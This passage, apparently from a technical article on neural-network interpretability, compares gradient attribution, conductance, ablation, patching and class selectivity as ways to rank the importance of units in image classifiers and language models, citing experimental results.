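| d | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The integrated scores add up to 10, the full value of y. This property is called completeness. The scores also give the redundant pair c and d the 4 points that single ablation misses. In this respect they are more informative than single ablation, which they are meant to approximate. But they are worse at predicting its results, since c scores 2 and removing it alone does not lower y by 2.

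Dhamdhere and colleagues adapted integrated gradients to hidden units and called the result conductance. The baseline is a blank network input, such as a black image, and the path runs from there to the real image. A unit's activation changes along the way, not necessarily at a steady rate. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give a simple formula for it:

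conductance = sum over small steps of (gradient with respect to the unit × change in the unit's activation)

The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and its output on the baseline.

### Four scores against single ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception with 100 ImageNet images. Their output metric was the logit of the network's top-ranked label. They removed filters one at a time, by setting each filter's bias to minus infinity so that its ReLU always gave zero, and recorded how far the logit fell. They then repeated the test on a small, 256-filter network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. The table gives the correlation between each score and the fall in the logit.

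| Score | Inception | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Internal influence, an earlier method, averages the gradient along the path without multiplying by the change in activation, so it is close to the gradient alone. Omitting this factor can make scores badly wrong. In the sentiment network, it reversed the sign of many scores because the omitted factors include word vectors with mostly negative entries.

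Activation does far worse here than in the pruning experiments of Molchanov and colleagues, where its correlation with the measured effect of removal was often above 0.5. Several differences in method probably contribute. Molchanov and colleagues ranked filters by the absolute change in the loss, while Dhamdhere and colleagues kept the sign, which a ReLU's activation doesn't show. In the sentiment network, the positive and negative effects of different filters largely cancelled out on most inputs. The Inception test also mixed filters from different layers, where raw activations are hard to compare.

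The comparison also covered only ten filters per image. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose the ten with the highest conductance and say that they "repeated this process" for the other scores. That could mean that they tested every score on those same ten filters, or that they chose a separate ten for each score. In the first case, they were using activation to rank filters already known to matter, which is harder than separating those filters from thousands that don't. In the second, the four correlations describe different filters. Either way, the correlation of 0.07 was not measured over the whole network.

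The near-perfect result for gradient times activation also needs a caveat. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step, so the test artificially favours that score. In the five-unit network, single ablation and gradient times activation both give c and d a score of zero, so conductance, which gives the pair credit, scores worse on the test.

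Two further tests avoid this problem. When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed together the filters with the highest conductance, the network changed its prediction after 3.7 removals on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. They don't report this test for activation or for gradient times activation.

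In the other test they took sets of five ImageNet labels, such as five kinds of boat, and used each score to choose a few filters. They then trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish the labels using only those filters. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Score used to choose filters | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 60.5% |
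| Internal influence | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 87.8% |

We might have expected activation to do well here, because the task is to recognise what is in the picture, without any intervention. But the researchers used plain average activations, and a contrast score would have been a stronger competitor.

### Ranking the latents of a language model

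The same gap appears with SAE latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained SAEs on the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet and gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento. The output metric was the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals.

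Of all the active latents, the five with the largest ablation effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation and the California latent 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution.

A second prompt shows that attribution did not pick out every latent related to Bryant. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, with "Boston" as the expected answer, the Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects. The California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as they should, since the state is irrelevant to that question.

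In another prompt, John says that he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". The researchers compared "sad" with "happy" as completions. The top two latents by either attribution or ablation were for needing to be alone and for sadness. Excluding latents that respond to the start of the text, the ranking by activation also began with needing to be alone, but next came a latent for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", then one for the word "alone". These last two follow the wording of the prompt more closely than what the model infers from it.

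Over the John prompt and the first Bryant prompt, attribution correlated with ablation at about 0.81, while activation correlated with it at about 0.12. Two prompts are a small sample, and the Transformer Circuits Thread paper calls the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, attribution and ablation mostly found latents for the words of the prompt or for the answer itself, with no interesting steps in between.

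Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Beyond Input Activations*. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, and kept only the questions that the language model Gemma 2 9B answered correctly. For each question, they ranked the latents of an SAE at the model's ninth layer by average activation over the prompt and, separately, by average gradient times activation, a method they call GradSAE. They then set the top latents to zero and counted how often the model still gave exactly the right answer.

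| Latents set to zero | Highest activation | Highest gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

The difference was greater deeper in the model. At layer 20, zeroing the larger set left 73.8 per cent of answers intact when Shu and colleagues chose latents by activation, and 9.1 per cent when they used the gradient. On Llama 3 8B, zeroing ten latents left 80.0 per cent of answers intact when they chose by activation, and 58.1 per cent when they used the gradient.

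The test favours the gradient score, because Shu and colleagues computed the gradient for the same answer, on the same prompt, that they then tried to disrupt, while average activation contains no information about the answer. But the gradient's information about the answer is also the reason to use it. Each passage in SQuAD comes with several questions. For two questions about the same passage, the top sets by activation shared 90 per cent of their latents, because activation depended mostly on the passage, and the top sets by gradient shared 50 per cent.

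Gradient attribution found good latents to remove, but swapping latents rarely redirected the model. Shu and colleagues also replaced the top ten latents for one question with the top ten for another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the second question instead. It did so 8.0 per cent of the time with latents chosen by gradient and 4.6 per cent with latents chosen by activation. Replacing more latents lowered both figures.

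### Units that attribution misses in transformers

Attribution does little harm when it wrongly ranks a unit near the top, because researchers can ablate or patch the top units and discard those that have no effect. Wrongly ranking a unit near the bottom is more serious, since nobody will test it. Kramár and colleagues looked for units wrongly ranked near the bottom in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one experiment, they patched activations from a prompt about Beijing and China into a prompt about Barcelona and Spain. They found two common causes of these errors.

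The first is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, then applies a softmax to the results to set how much weight each token gets. If one token already has nearly all the weight, small changes to the query or the key barely change the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change could shift the weight to another token. Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

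The second cause is cancellation between a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01 and the unit drops far down the list. Two of the neurons with the worst errors of this sort had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

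To prevent cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, recompute the scores each time, and average their absolute values. This takes one backward pass per layer. They call the method with both repairs AtP\*.

Even without the repairs, attribution patching found the most important units with less computation than any of the alternatives tested, such as patching units in random groups. Its errors affected a small minority of units. Cancellation also tends to depend on the exact prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces it. The researchers recommend the plain score for neurons when averaging this way. They also patch random subsets of the low-ranked units to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

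Marks and colleagues checked linear gradient estimates of the causal effects of SAE latents in Pythia-70M. The estimates were accurate except in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where they were too low. Integrated gradients with ten steps corrected much of the error, and the researchers used that version for their main experiments.

### From single units to circuits

A circuit is a set of units, with the connections between them, that accounts for some behaviour of a model. To test one, researchers keep the circuit and set everything else to its average activation. They then calculate

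faithfulness = (F with only the circuit − F with everything averaged) / (F of the full model − F with everything averaged)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Measuring faithfulness tests a ranking harder than removing units one by one, because the top-ranked units have to produce the behaviour together.

Marks and colleagues applied gradient attribution to verb agreement, for example whether Pythia-70M continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". Fewer than 100 nodes chosen by attribution explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison somewhat favors the nodes, because some were error terms, each holding everything an SAE had failed to reconstruct at one place in the model. Leaving out the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

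Marks and colleagues also used attribution to repair a classifier. It was meant to tell professors from nurses, but in its training data gender predicted profession perfectly. They found the latents that the classifier relied on, and a person ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. Its output matched the professor's or nurse's gender 54.0 per cent of the time, down from 87.4 per cent and close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

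Arora and colleagues argue that neurons did poorly in such comparisons for two reasons, neither inherent to neurons. First, earlier researchers had treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output as neurons. Unlike those coordinates, or the coordinates of the residual stream, the activations inside the block have a special status because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Switching to these inner activations made the circuits for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

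The second reason is the attribution method. Arora and colleagues replace integrated gradients with a relevance-based method called RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten their version of integrated gradients took. RelP keeps the forward pass the same but changes how the gradient passes through nonlinear steps. It treats σ(x) as a constant in functions of the form x·σ(x), and it also holds attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. Where the network multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient, because otherwise each quantity would be credited with the whole product. For example, if u = 2 and v = 3, their product is 6, but gradient times value is 6 for each, or 12 in total.

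Freezing a function this way also deals with saturation. If min(1, e) at e = 3 is replaced by e multiplied by a fixed 1/3, its gradient is no longer zero, and e gets its correct score of 2. But with the attention weights fixed, a unit gets no credit for changing where a head attends, which is the kind of effect that Kramár and colleagues worked to recover.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on verb agreement, making neurons comparable to SAE latents. RelP's advantage is smaller for larger parts of a model. On a benchmark for ranking the connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP and plain attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 or 0.16 for integrated gradients, depending on the version, and 0.74 for a random ranking.

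Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used attribution to identify 257 neurons, selected 23 of them by hand, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capitals of other states. Over 50 questions of this kind, steering just one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model give the state instead of its capital in most cases.

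A test on 10,000 addition problems shows how much an account based on activations can leave out. Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose attribution is higher for a random sum ending in 1 than for a random sum with a different last digit, with a probability of 0.999. An automatic description of the neuron, based on the text that activates it, refers to the word "and" before lists but doesn't mention digits.

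Attribution did not remove every uninformative unit. Twelve neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions, and Arora and colleagues removed them by hand because they were always active. Attribution may have selected these neurons because the team measured it from a baseline of zero, which gives credit to a unit that never changes, and used the sum of the five highest logits as the output metric, which gives credit to a unit for raising all five together. If the activations of these neurons barely vary, subtracting each neuron's average would have lowered their ranking, as it did with unit a.

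## The case for ablation, patching and steering

Gradient attribution estimates the effect of changing a unit, but many researchers prefer to change the unit and measure the effect directly. On this view, activation magnitude, frequency and attribution are only predictions of the experiment's result, and are wrong when they disagree with it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that ablation resembles standard practice in neuroscience and that some researchers regard it as a gold standard for interpretability.

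Causal importance is by definition a measured change, so we need no extra assumption to treat an intervention's score as a measure of it. Interventions also work where gradients fail, as with the saturated unit e. They can also reveal units that are active whenever a behaviour occurs but have no effect on it.

An intervention measures a network with one part replaced, and that network may do things the intact one never does. Most of the objections below come from this problem.

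### The procedures

To ablate a unit, a researcher runs the model twice on the same input, overwriting the unit's activation in the second run and letting all the later layers recompute. The methods differ only in the replacement value.

Zero and mean ablation replace a unit's activation with a constant. Resample ablation replaces it with the unit's activation on another input, drawn at random. Suppose a unit is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the other half. Mean ablation sets it to 5, a value that the later layers have never received, while resampling sets it to 0 or 10. Resampling makes the result noisy, because it depends on which input is drawn. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each test and still found large differences between the prompts.

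Patching also takes its value from another input, but the researcher picks one that differs from the original only in the property of interest. Patching can break the behaviour (noising) or restore it (denoising). Steering needs no second prompt, and researchers often use it at strengths well above those the model reaches by itself.

| Intervention | What goes in | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Whether the output depends on the unit being active at all |
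| Mean ablation | Average over a reference set | Whether the output depends on how this input differs from the average |
| Resample ablation | Value from a random input | Whether the output depends on the value fitting this input |
| Noising | Value from a matched prompt without the behaviour | Whether the unit is necessary |
| Denoising | Value from the prompt with the behaviour, put into the other run | Whether the unit is sufficient |
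| Steering | Present value plus a chosen amount | Whether pushing the unit can change the behaviour |

Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to show that whether a unit is necessary or sufficient depends on the rest of the network. Sufficiency also depends on what the two prompts share. If restoring one activation changes the model's answer from "Paris" back to "Rome", the unit is enough to specify the landmark, but the model still needs all the activations that identify the question as one about location, which both prompts produce.

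Steering can show that changing a unit changes the output without showing that the unit helped produce the original output. For example, steering unit b up from zero raises y, even though b contributed nothing to y on that input.

### The replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the choice of replacement value matters so much. Overwriting an activation deletes information about the input, and the effect of this deletion is what the researcher wants to measure. Overwriting may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict the rest of the model's internal state and produce a combination that never arose in training. Deletion and spoofing both lower performance, and the measured effect combines them.

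To reduce the spoofing, Li and Janson replace the activation with whichever constant does the least damage:

a\* = the constant a that minimises the average loss of the model with the unit fixed at a

Li and Janson replace a unit's activation with a constant, a\*, which they find by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The loss here measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. Since a\* is the same for every input, it deletes all the information the unit had about the input. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower average loss. If zero ablation does more damage than a\*, the extra damage can't come from deleting this information, because both methods delete all of it.

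In GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP block raised the loss by only 11.1 per cent as much as zero ablation did, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling, and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the increase in loss under the usual methods comes from spoofing.

Ablation methods differ less in how they rank heads than in the size of the effects they measure. Li and Janson compared each method with patching from a matched prompt that has random names in place of the originals. The rank correlation with patching was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. A researcher who only wants to know which heads matter most can use mean ablation with little loss of accuracy, but zero ablation may be badly misleading.

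Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without any information from the unit, so it doesn't suit every purpose. Like mean ablation, it gives a score of zero to a unit such as *a*, which contributes to the output but never changes.

In a 2026 experiment on the language model Gemma-2 2B, zero ablation and mean ablation gave different results for one latent, which is active on the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find which attention head drives the latent, the experimenter ablated the heads in the same layer one at a time and measured the latent's activation on 2,000 sequences that each contained a repetition.

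| Attention head | Change in the latent, zero ablation | Change in the latent, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation makes head 3 look like the latent's main source, but mean-ablating any of these heads leaves the latent as active as before or slightly more active. The zero-ablation result may have come from pushing the model into an abnormal state.

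But mean ablation can't settle the question here, because the averages came from the same 2,000 sequences. If head 3 adds the same repetition signal to every sequence, its average output contains that signal too, and mean ablation leaves it in place. If the latent depended linearly on the head's output, replacing that output with its average couldn't change the latent's average activation. A fairer test would take the average from sequences without repetitions.

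Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) took this precaution in *Interpretability in the Wild*, when they first studied the John and Mary sentences. In each sentence one name appears twice, and the model should give the other. They replaced activations with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three different names. An average over the original sentences would still have indicated that some name appears twice, which is part of what the model needs. They also tried zero ablation and got noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a constant.

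### Backup heads and self-repair

Units c and d in the five-unit network are redundant, so removing only one has no effect. Real models also have this kind of redundancy, and some of their parts change what they do after an ablation.

Wang and colleagues found three attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, and called them name movers. In the intact model, the correct name's logit is on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers together, but this difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated. The researchers called the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the ablation backup name movers. Four of these behaved much like name movers even before the ablation. The others behaved differently, for example by attending equally to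 both names.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit after ablation, when later layers can respond. In most layers and on most of the 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also harm the layers that use its output. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later parts of the network restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

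Some of the restoration came from later attention layers increasing their contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally suppress the preferred token but suppressed it less once the ablated layer stopped promoting it. Ablating the layer therefore removes both its own contribution and some of this suppression. These two changes partly cancel, as direct and indirect effects did in the errors of gradient attribution.

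How to interpret a small ablation effect depends on which kind of compensation produced it. With the suppressing layers, the small total effect accurately describes the intact model, where suppression already keeps the unit's net contribution small. Backup heads take over only after the name movers are removed, so the small effect they produce describes the damaged model. Both kinds occur in the name task, where *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39 per cent of the self-repair after the name movers' removal to two heads that normally suppress the copied name.

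All of this evidence comes from narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text, resampling single attention heads in several families of models, and computed

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in many heads in later layers, but it was erratic. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. The neurons that compensated also varied. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

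Part of the effect has nothing to do with backups. Before the final matrix computes the logits, most models divide the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

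Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.3, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.3 = −0.006, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets almost all of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where that head mattered most. It was above 1 on 91 per cent of those tokens when they resampled the head, and on all of them when they set it to zero. They roughly estimate that normalisation accounts for up to 30 per cent of self-repair.

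Rushing and Nanda think self-repair usually does little to undermine ablation as a way of ranking units. A few units matter far more than the rest, and repair is usually partial, so an important unit will probably stay near the top even if it loses a large fraction of its measured effect. I think this defence is weakest where repair differs most between units, since two heads with equal contributions may then get very different scores. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important a component is, the more likely it is to be robust to ablation.

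### Dormant pathways

Self-repair makes ablation understate a unit's role. Patching can also err the other way and give a large effect to something the model doesn't normally use. The problem arises when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component. They leave the rest of the vector alone and change only its component along a unit vector v:

new state = old state + (component of the other run's state along v − component of the old state along v) × v

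*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates what can go wrong using a network with three hidden units. On input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The output therefore equals x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit is disconnected because its weight is zero, and the second is dormant because its value is always 0, although changing it would affect the output.

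If we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had carried the input across, but the third unit hasn't changed. The patch used the difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to train a direction so that patching it produces the desired change in the output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name and how often the model switched to the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

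| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

In Makelov et al. (2023), patching a whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but patching one direction within that layer removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when they dropped the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. They consider the MLP direction an illusion and a direction in the residual stream faithful, and they support this view with further tests of the mechanism.

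Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same test to the third unit of the small network, which everybody agrees carries the signal. Its direction also has a part that can't reach the output, and without that part the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct answer fails the test too. They also read the 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 solves the task more than 90 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this last point, arguing that a component that consistently shifts the preference by half matters because three such components together would switch the answer.

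Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify illusions by itself, but their objection doesn't account for the −8 per cent. Patching the MLP direction had an effect that copying the entire layer did not, so the patch is weak evidence that the layer normally carries the information, whether or not we call the direction an illusion.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Training a direction to have a large effect selects for such parts. Across six small models, patching the whole state had no significant effect at 4,630 combinations of layer and text region, but patching the trained direction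 had a significant effect at 4,300 of them. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state.

The problem can occur without training. Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched the difference between two class averages, which had 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole state, and the average gradient, which had 0.93 times the effect. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. Their check also misses the dormant pathway in the three-unit network, because copying the whole state changes the output from 1 to 5 too.

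### Ablating one latent changes which others are active

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested how changing one SAE latent affects the latents in the next layer, using five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models. These SAEs give every latent a score, keep the k latents with the highest scores (16 out of 32,768 in most cases) and set the others to zero. Zeroing one latent changed which latents the next SAE kept in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Reducing a latent by a tenth did so in 19 to 25 per cent.

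The cutoff causes this. Suppose an SAE keeps two latents and the top three scores are 5.00, 1.00 and 0.99. An ablation elsewhere changes the last two to 0.99 and 1.01. These scores have changed by only 0.01 and 0.02, but one latent's activation drops from 1.00 to zero and the other's rises from zero to 1.01. In Li's tests, latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in activations, averaged over the ablations that altered the selection. In a ReLU SAE, which doesn't select latents by rank, those that switched on or off accounted for only 5 per cent.

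So a statement like "this latent activates that one" may describe the cutoff more than the model. The cutoff has less influence on the measured effect on the model's output. On verb agreement, Li found that the latents entering the selection accounted for only 8 per cent of the ablation's effect on the output. Much of the apparent change cancels out because the SAE's reconstruction error changes in the opposite direction when one latent replaces another. Predictions that allowed for the changed selection were far more accurate for the next layer's latents but less accurate for the output, where their average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for predictions that kept the original selection.

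A single latent can therefore have a well-defined effect on a chosen output metric without having a clean effect on other latents. When tracing a path from latent to latent, it is better to measure the scores before selection, because they change smoothly.

### The defenders' remedies

Supporters of intervention accept most of these problems and respond with more interventions. To handle redundancy, they ablate sets of units, because intervening on one at a time can miss an effect. In the name task, for example, Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each head in one layer of GPT-2 to carry the position of the repeated name. Patching any one head never switched the answer, but patching a direction across the layer's whole attention output switched it about 48 per cent of the time.

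Removing sets of heads also tests whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then check that the two still perform alike. If the circuit is missing a backup head, the full model will do better. This test catches errors that faithfulness misses. A smaller circuit without the backup and suppressing heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while their 26-head circuit came within 0.46, but the smaller circuit did much worse once they started removing heads.

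Matched controls address the problem of dormant pathways. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect beside the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, and attributing any excess to the choice of direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds controls that patch unrelated states and prompts that were not used in the search. It treats a circuit as well supported when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

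To check for spoofing, researchers can try several replacement values and see whether the ranking stays the same. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream the most, and suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed. They also suggest path patching, a method from Wang and colleagues that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later parts of the model. This can separate a head's direct effect from the compensation that follows.

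None of these remedies makes the search exhaustive. Wang and colleagues found that their circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. They then built sets to remove one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap between the circuit and the full model. The worst set produced a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, and most of these sets mixed heads from several classes in no obvious pattern.

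## Important for overall accuracy or for one class

Suppose a unit in an image classifier responds strongly to beds, but removing it barely changes the network's accuracy. The later layers may make little use of the unit, in which case it has a strong response but little effect. Or they may use it to classify pictures of bedrooms, but removing it barely changes accuracy measured over hundreds of kinds of scene, most of which have no bed. Between 2018 and 2020 several groups argued over these two explanations, using units that respond to one class much more than to the others.

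### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured this preference with an index adapted from neuroscience. They averaged each unit's activation over the test images of each class and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest of the class averages and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes. For a ReLU unit, the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). Here are four invented units in a network with ten classes:

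| Unit | Average on its top class | Average on the other nine | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always strongly active | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Strong, with a mild preference | 10 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Equally active on five classes | 1 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Faint, on one class only | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by magnitude would put the first two units at the top and the last one at the bottom, while ranking by selectivity would reverse this order. Selectivity also doesn't change when we rescale a unit's weights, because the scale cancels out. It does depend on the number of classes. A unit that is equally active on ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a selectivity of 0.98, although its activation doesn't distinguish those ten from each other. Morcos and colleagues point out a different weakness: a unit carrying a little information about every class gets a low score.

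### Selective units and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They set units to zero one at a time and measured the change in test loss. In the CIFAR-10 networks, mean ablation harmed performance more than zero ablation did. Li and Janson later found the opposite in GPT-2.

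Morcos and colleagues found little evidence that removing a network's more selective units does more damage. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective maps was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading. But they tested selectivity for classes, and left open whether the result holds for simpler features such as curves.

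Part of the negative correlation may come from mixing layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, observed that neurons in early layers tend to be less selective, but ablating them tends to do more damage. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them one at a time lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them one at a time lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective unit matters more, yet the rank correlation over all four units is −0.6. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

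Amjad and colleagues tested whether the class information in a neuron predicts how much its removal harms a small fully connected network. They ranked neurons by several measures of class information, including a version of selectivity, and removed them cumulatively from the top or bottom of the list. When they ranked all the neurons in the network together, high scores predicted the harm poorly. When they ranked each layer separately, removing high-scoring neurons generally did more harm than removing random ones.

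This can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer and found that most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, while the later layers showed none. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training using their average and spread over a batch of examples, may account for some of the difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found that the link between selectivity and damage was weak in networks trained with it.

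### One class in 365

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that measuring only overall accuracy hid the damage done by removing a unit. They trained classifiers on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. In the AlexNet trained on Places, one unit responds most strongly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

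Each class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

overall drop = (sum of the drops in all classes) / 365

The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms add up to 38 points, which is about 0.1 points when averaged over all 365 classes. Places has 200 test photographs per class, or 73,000 in total. Without the unit, the network misclassified 46 more photographs of youth hostels and 30 more of bedrooms, for a total of 76. A few other classes improved, which offset some of the losses.

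Removing other units also hurt accuracy on one class far more than overall accuracy. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Picking the worst of 365 classes will make almost any change look harmful, since some class is bound to do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared units with random directions. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a unit typically did, so the concentration of damage in a few classes isn't just an effect of picking the worst class.

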